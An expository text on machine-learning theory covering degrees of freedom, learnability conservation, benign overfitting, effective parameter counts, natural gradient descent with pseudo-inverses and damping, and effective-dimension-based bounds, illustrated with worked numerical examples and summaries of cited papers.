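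Statisticians also define degrees of freedom for other methods. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) starts from the classical definition, which is the sum over training samples of the covariance between each label and its prediction, divided by σ². The expected squared error on new labels drawn at the same training inputs exceeds that on the training labels by 2σ²/M times this number.

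An interpolating model predicts each training label exactly, so it has M degrees of freedom. Its expected error on new labels at the training inputs is 2σ², half from noise in the training labels and half from noise in the new ones. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that this error is the same for any number of parameters, so a second descent can appear only at new inputs.

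### How the eigenvalues divide up the rank

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) describes how the samples in kernel regression are divided among the patterns it can learn. Kernel regression is linear regression on a possibly infinite list of features computed from the input. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the features at two inputs. Its eigenfunctions φᵢ are the patterns that the regression can learn, and each has an eigenvalue λᵢ. For isotropic linear regression, the eigenfunctions are the d input variables and every eigenvalue is 1.

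Simon and colleagues measure how well the method learns a function φᵢ by its learnability. When φᵢ is the true function and the training labels are noiseless, learnability is the product of φᵢ and the predicted function, averaged over new inputs and over training sets. It ranges from 0, when the prediction contains none of φᵢ, to 1, when the prediction reproduces φᵢ fully.

They proved that without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to the number of samples, M. Because of this conservation law, raising one eigenvalue can make its pattern easier to learn only by making the others harder to learn. With a penalty, the total is smaller. For a given training set, the total is the trace of K(K + zI)⁻¹, where K is now the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. This trace is the number of degrees of freedom of the ridge fit, and without a penalty it equals the rank of K.

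The division of learnability depends on the population eigenvalues:

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ solves Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + z/κ = M.

Without a penalty, κ is the scale at which the effective dimension of the population matrix equals the number of samples. Patterns with eigenvalues well above κ are learned almost completely, while patterns with eigenvalues well below κ are hardly learned at all.

If the true function contains φᵢ with coefficient vᵢ, the expected squared error on new noisy labels is

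[M/(M − Σ Lᵢ²)] × (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²).

For isotropic inputs with more parameters than samples and no penalty, every learnability is M/d. Substituting this and subtracting the σ² for new labels gives the formula of Hastie and colleagues. The factor in square brackets measures how much the fit amplifies noise. With 100 samples, the learnabilities add up to 100 in every overparameterised row of the table. Each is 0.91 with 110 parameters, which gives a factor of 11, and 0.1 with 1,000 parameters, which gives a factor of 1.11. The error is therefore largest when nearly all the learnability is concentrated in about as many patterns as there are samples.

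The conservation law is exact, but the derivation of the error formula is not rigorous, because it assumes that replacing the features with independent Gaussian variables of the same variance leaves the error unchanged. Other researchers have derived equivalent formulas in many ways, using methods from statistical physics and statistics. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews these derivations and uses the formulas for its own predictions.

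The law also shows that some functions take too many samples to learn in practice. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. For strings of odd length d and rotation-invariant kernels, Simon and colleagues show that 2^(d−1) or more patterns are at least as learnable as parity. With 21 bits and 10,000 samples, the learnability of parity is therefore at most 0.01, and the error is at least 98% of the error from always predicting zero.

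### When fitting noise does little harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* asks when the pseudo-inverse can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the true function. The answer depends on two effective ranks of the eigenvalues that remain after removing the k largest:

- r_k = (sum of the remaining eigenvalues)/(largest remaining eigenvalue)
- R_k = (sum of the remaining eigenvalues)²/(sum of their squares)

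The first effective rank determines where to split the spectrum. The cutoff k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of M. The fit estimates the k* directions above the cutoff much as ordinary regression would, and spreads most of the label noise over the directions below it. The second effective rank measures how thinly the noise spreads. Up to constant factors, the error from noise is

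σ²(k*/M + M/R_k*).

If k* is comparable to M, or no cutoff exists, the error from noise is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 samples, 10 directions with eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 directions with eigenvalue 0.0001. The cutoff is k* = 10 and R_k* = 100,000, so the expression gives σ²(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02σ². The learnability formula, with κ = 0.01, leads to the same result:

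| Directions | Learnability of each | Total learnability | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with eigenvalue 1 | 0.990 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 with eigenvalue 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 990.1 | 9.8 |

The noise factor is 1,000/(1,000 − 19.6), or about 1.02. 99% of the fit's learnability is in directions that help it fit the labels but barely affect new predictions. If the signal lies in the 10 large directions, the total error is close to 0.02σ². With 100,010 isotropic inputs, the sample rank would still be 1,000, but the fit would lose 99% of the signal.

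Noise does little harm in the small directions, but the fit recovers only about 1% of any signal there. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) describes two separate ways interpolation can fail. A poorly spread tail of eigenvalues causes variance, and a signal in an unfavourable direction causes bias. The original theorem limits the bias by requiring r₀, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, to be small compared with M. In the example, r₀ is 20.

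In an infinite-dimensional input space with a fixed covariance, benign overfitting requires the covariance eigenvalues to decay at a rate within a narrow range. If the k-th eigenvalue is 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), the test error approaches the optimum only when α = 1 and β > 1. In a finite-dimensional space whose dimension grows faster than the number of samples, the test error approaches the optimum for many slowly decaying spectra.

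Laitinen Imanov and Turhan (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, show that the property is also fragile, because a change to the covariance matrix that is vanishingly small relative to the whole matrix can destroy it. In the example with 1,000 samples, raising 1,000 of the small eigenvalues from 0.0001 to 0.01 changes none of them by more than 1% of the largest eigenvalue, but the noise error rises from 0.02σ² to about 0.19σ². An accurate estimate of the large eigenvalues is therefore not enough to predict the error of an interpolating fit. The paper proposes comparing the logarithms of the eigenvalues instead.

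These results concern the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other norms and finds that whether benign overfitting occurs can depend on whether the data are Gaussian, as it does for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

### Counting parameters at new inputs

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that double descent partly reflects a poor choice of horizontal axis. It shows that the pseudo-inverse solution with more features than samples is equivalent to building M new features from the training inputs, without the labels, and then fitting ordinary least squares to them. Beyond the peak, adding raw features improves the M new features but does not increase the number of fitted coefficients.

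To separate the two effects, Curth and colleagues trained regressions on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using random nonlinear features. They varied the number of new features in the fit and the number of surplus raw features independently. With the surplus fixed, the error followed the traditional U-shape as the number of fitted features grew. Adding raw features while keeping the number of fitted features fixed reduced the error. They could move the peak, remove it or create several peaks by switching from one kind of increase to the other at different points.

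They also propose a count of effective parameters that takes the new inputs into account. A linear regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the count is M times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. At each training input, an interpolating model puts weight 1 on that input's label and 0 on the rest, so the count over the training inputs is M, but it can be very different at new inputs.

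Patil and colleagues have another count for new inputs. They take the gap between a model's test and training error and find the number of parameters at which ordinary least squares with Gaussian inputs has the same gap. Their "intrinsic" version trains and tests on pure noise. For the earlier example with 100 samples and r² = 5σ², the counts are approximately:

| Parameters | Sample rank | Curth and colleagues, new inputs | Patil and colleagues, intrinsic | Total error (units of σ²) |
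|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 91 | 10.45 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 41 | 4.61 |

Unlike the rank, both counts differ between the interpolating models. The error is U-shaped when plotted against either count. It is high at 1,000 parameters because signal is lost, lower at 200, and high again at 110 because of noise.

However, neither count is an independent predictor of the error. The variance of a weighted sum of labels is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so Curth and colleagues' count at new inputs is the noise error multiplied by M/σ². It ignores the bias, so it decreases as the number of parameters grows from 200 to 1,000, while the total error rises. Patil and colleagues also define a version that includes the bias, but calculating it requires an estimate of the test error. These counts put errors on a more familiar scale and help explain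 them after the fact.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes a similar distinction but measures information instead of parameters. The information the fit stores about the training labels stays constant once the model interpolates, but the amount of label noise that affects predictions at new inputs peaks together with the test error. A small ridge penalty removes both peaks.

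The effective dimension of XᵀX at a fixed scale z cannot reproduce the second descent in linear regression, because it never falls as input variables are added. Adding a variable never lowers an eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that the effective dimension rises and then falls in both a linear model and a deep network. In a linear model, the fall requires the size of the features or the scale z to change with the number of parameters.

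### From linear regression to deep networks

The results apply most directly to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) replace the inputs, the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, and the λᵢ are σ² times the eigenvalues of the population Fisher matrix at the initial weights θ₀. Gradient descent on the squared error then finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the data. The eigenvalues are usually far from equal, so the formula for isotropic inputs does not apply, but the formula based on learnabilities may.

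Simon and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The measured learnabilities and test errors agreed well with the predictions on three artificial problems and on pairs of classes from two image datasets. In one of these experiments, the agreement remained good for networks as narrow as 20 units per layer.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replaced numerical computation of the kernel's eigenvalues with an analytical approximation. The approximate eigenfunctions are polynomials of the inputs, and each eigenvalue is a product of input covariance eigenvalues, multiplied by a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. For example, if two input directions have variances 1 and 0.1, the quadratic eigenfunction along the first has an eigenvalue 100 times that of the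 quadratic eigenfunction along the second. Using this approximation and a polynomial decomposition of the labels, they predicted how kernel regression error falls with the number of samples on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. The approximation was less accurate for simpler datasets such as MNIST, whose inputs are further from Gaussian.

Most practical networks change their features substantially as they train, so the eigenvalues at the initial weights do not describe the final model. Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change the behaviour of an interpolating fit. Even for networks that stay close to linear, the theorem in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* does not apply directly, because it assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent variables. Some of the theory may still hold for networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues also trained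 three-layer networks of this kind, and found that the kernel eigenvalues predicted the order in which the networks learned different polynomials. The training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends Curth and colleagues' measure of effective parameters to deep networks by approximating each training step as linear, rather than training as a whole. It finds that the effective number of parameters differs between training and test inputs in these networks too.

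*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. One likely reason is early stopping, which limits the fit along directions with small eigenvalues, much as a ridge penalty does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the second descent does not guarantee that larger models are better. In the isotropic example, the error rises again from 3.47σ² at 181 parameters towards 5σ², the error of always predicting zero, as more parameters are added.

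## Training with the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher matrix

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the pseudo-inverse solution, but it can be slow. The error along each eigenvector of the sample Fisher matrix shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 times the smallest nonzero one, a step size that suits the largest removes only 0.1% of the error along the smallest one's eigenvector per step, so halving that error takes about 700 steps. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in the 1990s, evens out these rates by dividing the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding nonzero eigenvalue.

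### One natural gradient step

Ordinary gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss L falls fastest per unit of distance in parameter space. Natural gradient descent measures distance by the change in the model's output distribution instead. For a small parameter change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is about ½δᵀFδ. Minimising ∇L·δ + δᵀFδ/(2η), where η is the step size, gives

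Fδ = −η∇L.

The natural-gradient step δ solves Fδ = −η∇L. If F is invertible, the solution is unique. In an overparameterised model, F computed from the training sample is singular. For squared error, the equation still has solutions, because the gradient is a combination of the rows of the Jacobian and so lies in the range of F. These solutions differ only by vectors in the null space of F, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest one, δ = −ηF⁺∇L.

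Take the model f(x) = a·b·x at a = 2, b = 1, with E[x²] = 1 and unit noise variance, and suppose that the true function is 3x. Up to a constant, the loss is ½(ab − 3)², and its gradient is (ab − 3)(b, a) = (−1, −2). Since F⁺ = F/25, a full step (η = 1) is

δ = (0.2, 0.4).

The new parameters are a = 2.2 and b = 1.4, and their product is 3.08. To first order the product rises by 1, and the extra 0.08 is the change in a times the change in b. A second step brings the product to 3.0004.

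Adding the null direction (2, −1) to δ gives (2.2, −0.6), which also solves the equation. But this step leads to a = 4.2 and b = 0.4, whose product is 1.68. Steps that are equivalent to first order can therefore have very different results, and short steps are safer.

### Damping and small eigenvalues

Most implementations use (F + ρI)⁻¹ instead of F⁺, where ρ is a small positive number called the damping. In the example, the damped step is (1, 2)/(5 + ρ). With ρ = 0.1 it is (0.196, 0.392), and it approaches (0.2, 0.4) as ρ shrinks to zero. The direction stays the same because the gradient is an eigenvector of F.

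In general, damping multiplies the pseudo-inverse step along each eigenvector by λ/(λ + ρ). The effective dimension at scale ρ is the sum of these factors. If the gradient has a component of 1 along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 5 and 0.05, the steps have these sizes:

| Damping | Step along eigenvalue 5 | Step along eigenvalue 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
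| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |

With heavy damping the two steps are almost equal, as in ordinary gradient descent. *Neural-network quantum states for the nuclear many-body problem* (2026) also describes how more damping shortens the step and rotates it towards the ordinary gradient.

The pseudo-inverse is unstable when an eigenvalue is small but nonzero. At a = b = 0.01, the nonzero eigenvalue of the two-parameter model is 0.0002. A full step towards a target product of 3 adds about 150 to each parameter, and the product becomes about 22,500. With damping of 0.1, each parameter rises by about 0.3 and the product becomes about 0.1. At a = b = 0, the gradient and the Fisher matrix are both zero, so the parameters do not move.

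### What a change of parameters leaves unchanged

The pseudo-inverse depends on the units of the parameters, which seems to undermine the main appeal of the natural gradient. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, resolve this problem by separating the movement of the parameters from the change in the model's output distribution.

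Their first theorem shows that, to first order, the model's movement is the projection of the steepest direction in the space of all distributions onto the directions that parameter changes can produce. This holds for every generalised inverse, because two solutions that differ by a null direction move the model identically. The second theorem follows from the first, because a smooth, reversible change of parameters preserves the set of directions available to the model and therefore the projection.

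The movement of the parameters does change. Substituting a = 10c in the example and taking a full step in c and b gives the second row of this table:

| Parameters | Change in a | Change in b | First-order change in ab | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 3.08 |
| c and b | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1 | 3.02 |

The last column shows that the invariance is exact only for infinitely small steps. Van Oostrum and colleagues point out that finite steps depend on the parametrisation even when the Fisher matrix is invertible.

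The invariance can also fail at special points. If the set of distributions is a curve that crosses itself, two parameter values give the same distribution at the crossing, and the natural gradient follows a different branch for each. Another failure can occur where the derivative of the parametrisation is zero. If a model's parameter is its mean, the natural gradient moves the mean towards the data from any starting value. But if the mean is θ³, the gradient and the Fisher matrix are both zero at θ = 0, and the mean stays there. This does not contradict the second theorem, because the cube root is not smooth at zero. Van Oostrum and colleagues use cubes of this kind to prove that the only update rule independent of every parametrisation is one that never moves the model. They also show that, where the set of distributions is smooth, this second failure affects only a subset of measure zero.

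*Parametrization independence of natural gradient flow*, an informal note, gives an example in which the invariance lasts for only part of training. A coefficient β starts at 1, and its best value is −1. If training takes infinitely small steps on β itself, β crosses zero at time 0.69 and continues towards −1. If β = exp(w), β follows the same path until that time, but w then diverges to minus infinity, so β cannot go below zero.

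A more important restriction for test error is that the sample matrix is computed from only the training inputs, so the theorems guarantee that the predictions change in the same way on those inputs, but not on new ones. In the earlier regression with a single measurement, a full step from zero gives the pseudo-inverse solution, and its prediction at the new input (1, 0) depends on the units of the second input.

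### Solving a smaller system

In a large network, F is too big to invert directly. A short identity avoids this. Let J be the Jacobian on M training inputs with one output, and let r be the list of prediction errors. With unit noise, F = JᵀJ/M and ∇L = Jᵀr/M, so the damped natural gradient is (JᵀJ + ρMI)⁻¹Jᵀr. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(JᵀJ + ρMI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + ρMI).

Multiplying on the left by the inverse of the first bracket and on the right by the inverse of the last gives

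Jᵀ(JJᵀ + ρMI)⁻¹ = (JᵀJ + ρMI)⁻¹Jᵀ.

This is the push-through identity. The matrix to invert on the right has one row per parameter, while the matrix on the left has one row per sample. If the rows of J are linearly independent, the damping can go to zero, which leaves

δ = −ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

In the two-parameter example with one training input x = 1, J is (1, 2), JJᵀ is the number 5 and r is −1. The formula gives (1, 2)/5 = (0.2, 0.4) without using a 2 × 2 matrix.

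Solving directly in parameter space takes on the order of D³ operations for D parameters. The slowest step of the smaller problem is computing JJᵀ, which takes on the order of M²D operations for a batch of M samples. With a million parameters and batches of 1,000 samples, the direct solve takes about 10¹⁸ operations and computing JJᵀ takes about 10¹².

The formula also shows why the method can be fast. To first order, the update δ changes the training predictions by Jδ = −ηr, so it multiplies every training error by 1 − η, whatever the eigenvalues are.

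### Convergence on the training data

For this first-order argument to imply fast training, the Jacobian must keep its rank and the steps must not be so large that higher-order terms matter. Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin (2018), in *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks*, avoid the second difficulty by studying infinitely small steps. Let P be the product of a deep linear network's weight matrices and P* the least-squares solution. Away from saddle points such as all-zero weights, and without a bottleneck, they show that

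dP/dt = P* − P.

The distance to the best solution then decays as e^(−t), and the excess loss as e^(−2t), at any depth and for every generalised inverse. In the two-parameter example, the product ab equals 3 − e^(−t). A bottleneck restricts the directions in which P can move, and the equation then includes projection matrices that depend on the weights.

For one choice of generalised inverse, the update for each layer requires inverting only the covariance matrices of the layer's inputs and of its backpropagated errors. In a network with 16 layers of width 20, which has 6,400 parameters, each of these matrices is only 20 × 20. The result also explains why approximations that ignore the interactions between layers can work. Each block in a given row of the generalised inverse contributes the same amount to the natural gradient, so the diagonal block alone gives the right direction, even though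 the blocks of F that link different layers are not small.

Bernacchia and colleagues tested their formula on three linear networks with 12 or 16 layers. It reached the lowest achievable error after a few passes through 10,000 examples, while stochastic gradient descent with a tuned step size slowed down early. In a nonlinear network that compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits, the natural gradient needed far fewer examples but saved only a modest amount of computing time.

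Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a result for finite steps in nonlinear networks. It needs two conditions:

- At the initial weights, the rows of the Jacobian on the training set are linearly independent. This requires at least as many parameters as samples.
- Within a certain distance of the initial weights, the Jacobian changes by at most C/3 times its smallest initial singular value, where C is below ½.

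For any step size η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², each step then multiplies the squared training error by at most 1 − η. With C = 0.1, the largest allowed step size is about 0.66, and each step of that size removes at least 66% of the squared error.

It is hard to show that real networks meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues do so for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and unit-length inputs, no two of which are parallel. The required width grows at least as the fourth power of the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, that factor is already 10¹², so the theorem does not cover networks of practical size. At such widths, the guaranteed convergence rate does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, whereas the rate in the corresponding theorems for gradient descent does. However, gradient descent may converge faster than those theorems guarantee.

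Approximations to the Fisher matrix can train very wide networks as fast as the exact matrix. Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, studied squared error in the limit of infinite width, where a network is linear in its weights throughout training. If the approximation keeps one block for each layer and sets the rest of the matrix to zero, every training error still shrinks at the same rate. The step must be smaller by a factor equal to the number of layers, because each layer's update would correct the whole error on its own.

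They obtained similar results for K-FAC, which builds each layer's block from two small matrices, and for an approximation with a separate block for each hidden unit. The main results for these two approximations assume one output and linearly independent inputs. Purely diagonal approximations improved on gradient descent but did not equalise the rates.

Including more of the true Fisher matrix does not always improve training. When Karakida and Osawa added the blocks that link neighbouring layers, training worked well with four layers. With five, the matrix of layer interactions is singular, and training diverged as the damping approached zero. The singularity recurs with every three layers added.

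### Test error after faster training

These theorems concern the training error. In the infinite-width limit, exact natural gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent from the same initial weights converge to the same solution, which is the closest to those weights among all solutions that fit the data. Their test errors are therefore equal, and the natural gradient improves only the speed. The approximations reach different solutions because each in effect uses a different measure of distance from the initial weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Karakida and Osawa found comparable test accuracies, with no method consistently best.

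Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on test error for their ReLU networks that matches an earlier bound for gradient descent. The faster method therefore has an equally good guarantee, but the two methods' test errors can differ.

Gradient descent and natural gradient descent give different results when stopped early, even if their final solutions agree. Early stopping limits how closely gradient descent fits directions with small eigenvalues, whereas natural gradient descent fits all directions at the same rate. In linear regression with weights initialized at zero, stopping natural gradient descent early therefore multiplies the whole pseudo-inverse solution by a number between 0 and 1.

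In the earlier example with 110 isotropic inputs, 100 samples and a signal of 5σ², the interpolating solution has an error of 10.45σ². Scaling it by the best factor, about 0.31, reduces the error to 3.6σ², compared with about 2.0σ² for ridge regression with the best penalty. Damping can remove this difference, because a single full step with damping ρ is exactly ridge regression with penalty ρM. With ρ = 0.22, the error after one step is 2.0σ², but further steps move the fit back towards interpolation.

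Outside the infinite-width limit, the two methods can also converge to different functions. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) studies problems in which the parametrisation helps gradient descent find a good solution. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of a linear function is a product of L weights. With L = 2, gradient descent changes a coefficient β = ab at a speed proportional to a² + b², so large coefficients grow faster than small ones. This favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are near zero. But the natural gradient divides by a² + b², which is the nonzero Fisher eigenvalue in the two-parameter model.

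For classification with more parameters than samples, Kerekes and colleagues proved that the natural gradient makes the network's raw outputs on the training inputs grow in proportion to the labels, coded as −1 and 1. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and a Jacobian with linearly independent rows. In a linear model trained with the pseudo-inverse, the weights converge in direction to the minimum-norm least-squares fit to those labels. Gradient descent in a diagonal network instead approaches a large-margin classifier, where the margin is defined in a way that favours sparsity more strongly as the depth L grows.

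Their main experiment used 1,000 independent Gaussian inputs and a true classifier with 20 nonzero coefficients:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 2 or 3 layers | up to 90% accuracy with fewer than 1,000 samples |
| Natural gradient, sample matrix | chance level with fewer than 1,000 samples, and worse than gradient descent with more |
| Natural gradient, population matrix | better than with the sample matrix, but still worse than gradient descent |

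A diagonal network with four layers did no better than gradient descent directly on the coefficients. Kerekes and colleagues suspect that two million training steps were too few for the network's bias to take effect.

The theorem does not explain accuracy at chance level. With 500 samples, a large-size approximation gives about 66% accuracy for the minimum-norm fit to the labels. Some of the failure may therefore come from the generalised inverse the algorithm uses or from how it handles tiny eigenvalues numerically. The comparison with the population matrix is more informative, because that version also performed worse than gradient descent.

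A second, cleaner experiment was to fill in the missing entries of a rank-5 matrix, written as a product of several full-size matrices. Gradient descent on the factors tends towards low-rank solutions, which fill in the missing entries well. The Fisher matrix with respect to the entries is a multiple of the identity, so the natural gradient changes each observed entry separately and leaves the missing ones at their initial values. An extensive search found no training settings that made the natural gradient work. Kerekes and colleagues also gave shallow networks the initial weights of deeper ones, which made little difference, so the benefit of depth came from the training dynamics.

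They chose both problems because a bias towards simple solutions helps there, and they do not conclude that natural gradients generalise badly overall. They cite a 2020 analysis by Amari and colleagues, in which gradient descent generalised better with clean labels, while the natural gradient could have an advantage with noisy labels or a misspecified model. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) shows that, with finite steps, the bias of gradient descent depends on the step size and the whole path of training as well as the architecture.

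### Physics, quantum states and large models

Natural gradients have been most successful where the labels contain no noise, as in physics-informed neural networks, which approximate the solution of a differential equation by reducing the equation's residual at sampled points. *Improving Energy Natural Gradient Descent through Woodbury, Momentum, and Randomization* (Guzmán-Cordero, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) used the push-through identity to train such networks with up to a million weights on consumer hardware. Its methods reached the same error as the original energy natural gradient descent up to 75 times faster. The effective dimension of JJᵀ at the scale of the damping was only slightly below the batch size, which limited the savings from low-rank approximations.

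Jnini and Vella (2025), in *Dual Natural Gradient Descent for Scalable Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, solved the equivalent damped problem for networks with up to 12.8 million parameters. The final errors were between 10 and 1,000 times lower than with first-order and quasi-Newton methods. These are errors in the solution of the equation, not just training errors. In this setting, however, there is no label noise to fit and new sample points are easy to generate, so better optimisation leads fairly directly to better predictions. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) uses the same identity for networks that represent geometric shapes.

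Physicists use the method to find the lowest-energy state of a quantum system. A system of N two-state particles has 2^N amplitudes, which a neural network can represent compactly. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) explains the standard training method, stochastic reconfiguration, which replaces the Fisher matrix with the quantum geometric tensor. For real-valued wave functions, this tensor is a quarter of the Fisher matrix of the measurement probabilities.

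The same rank problems arise in variational Monte Carlo. *jVMC 2.0* (2026) notes that many parameter settings usually represent the same quantum state, and *Algorithms for variational Monte Carlo calculations of fermion projected entangled pair states* (2025) calls the matrix "almost always ill-conditioned". Researchers therefore add damping, and for large networks they use minSR, a version of the push-through identity. According to *Modeling light-matter coupled systems with neural quantum states* (2026), minSR makes computation grow linearly rather than cubically with the number of parameters. Training minimises a known energy, so there are no labels to overfit.

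Language models are too large for the exact method, and their optimisers depart from it in several ways. Shampoo and its relatives build a compact approximation from the covariances of gradients. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that efficient versions converge faster than Adam, a common optimiser, and take a similar time per step. Shampoo uses matrix powers instead of the inverse. *DyKAF* (2025) approximates the empirical Fisher matrix, which is computed from observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model. The optimiser in *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) also uses observed labels. *FISMO* (2026) combines a factored Fisher matrix with Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal.

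The convergence theorems for the pseudo-inverse do not cover these methods, so the evidence for their speed is experimental. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) lists several recent studies of the implicit bias of Muon and related optimisers, meaning their effect on which solution training reaches.

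## Bounds on test error from the effective dimension

A network's training error does not show how well it will predict on new inputs, whichever optimiser reached it. Upper bounds on test error have the form

test error ≤ training error + penalty,

where the penalty grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks as the number of samples grows. If the penalty depends on the number of parameters D, it is usually useless for a network with more parameters than samples. Several groups have therefore tried to replace D with a count based on the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix or the Hessian.

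### MacKay's effective number of parameters

In 1992 David MacKay arrived at the effective dimension by asking how many parameters the data determine. Let u be the coordinate along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix for the whole dataset, with eigenvalue λ, and let its prior be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/z. If the model is linear with Gaussian noise, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−λ(u − û)²/2), where û is the best-fitting value. Multiplying this by the prior, which is proportional to exp(−zu²/2), gives a Gaussian posterior with mean ûλ/(λ + z) and variance 1/(λ + z).

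In each direction, the posterior variance is z/(λ + z) times the prior variance, so the data reduce the variance by a fraction λ/(λ + z). The sum of these fractions over all directions is the effective dimension N(z).

MacKay also chose z from the data, by maximising the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The best z satisfies z|θ̂|² = N(z), where θ̂ is the posterior mean. With a single direction, the best prior variance 1/z is û² − 1/λ, the squared estimate minus the variance due to noise. For λ = 5 and û = 1, the prior variance is 0.8, so z = 1.25 and N = 0.8. If û is 0.4, its square is smaller than the noise variance of 0.2, so the best z is infinite and N = 0. When z is chosen from the data, the effective dimension of a linear model depends on the labels, unlike the rank.

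John Moody used the phrase "effective number of parameters" slightly earlier, in 1991, for a similar sum in nonlinear regression, as Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron note in *Flatness After All?* (2025).

### Invariance and stability

The rank is invariant under a change of units but not stable under tiny perturbations, and the effective dimension is stable but not invariant. Rescaling the prior along with the parameters removes the dependence on units, as the model f(x) = a·b·x at a = 2, b = 1 shows:

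| Change | Rows of the Fisher matrix | Rank | N, prior variance 1 for each parameter | N, prior rescaled with the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Last entry raised by 0.000001 | (1, 2), (2, 4.000001) | 2 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| a written as 10c | (100, 20), (20, 4) | 1 | 0.990 | 0.833 |

The last column replaces zI with Λ, a general inverse covariance matrix for the prior, so the effective dimension becomes the trace of F(F + Λ)⁻¹. If a has prior variance 1, then c = a/10 has prior variance 0.01, and the diagonal entries of Λ are 100 and 1. In general, the substitution θ = Aθ′ turns F into AᵀFA and Λ into AᵀΛA, and the factors of A cancel in the trace.

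A count that depends only on F cannot be useful if it is both independent of the parameters' units and stable under small changes in F. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1) and (1, δ) differ only in the units of the second parameter, so such a count is the same for every positive δ. As δ shrinks to zero, stability requires the count to have that same value for (1, 0). It therefore cannot distinguish a model with one working parameter from a model with two.

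Counting the eigenvalues above a threshold gives neither property. In *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, the later version of their paper on lightlike neuromanifolds, Sun and Nielsen (2019) point out that such a count depends on the parametrisation. The count also jumps whenever an eigenvalue crosses the threshold.

### Counting boxes at a finite resolution

The principle of minimum description length favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For regular models, the classical complexity term is

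(D/2) log(M/2π) + log ∫ √det F(θ) dθ,

where M is the number of samples. If F is singular everywhere, the integral is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, replace this formula with a count of boxes. With M samples, one can distinguish parameters roughly 1/√M apart, if the Fisher matrix defines the distance. Let q = M/2π. If F is constant and the parameters fill a unit cube, it takes about Π √(1 + qλᵢ) boxes of this size to cover the cube. A null direction contributes a factor of 1. In an ordinary D-dimensional space the number of boxes would be about (√q)^D, so they define the dimension as

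d_q = Σ log(1 + qλᵢ)/log q.

If F varies over the parameter space, the definition uses the logarithm of the average number of boxes over that space. It also rescales F so that its average trace is D.

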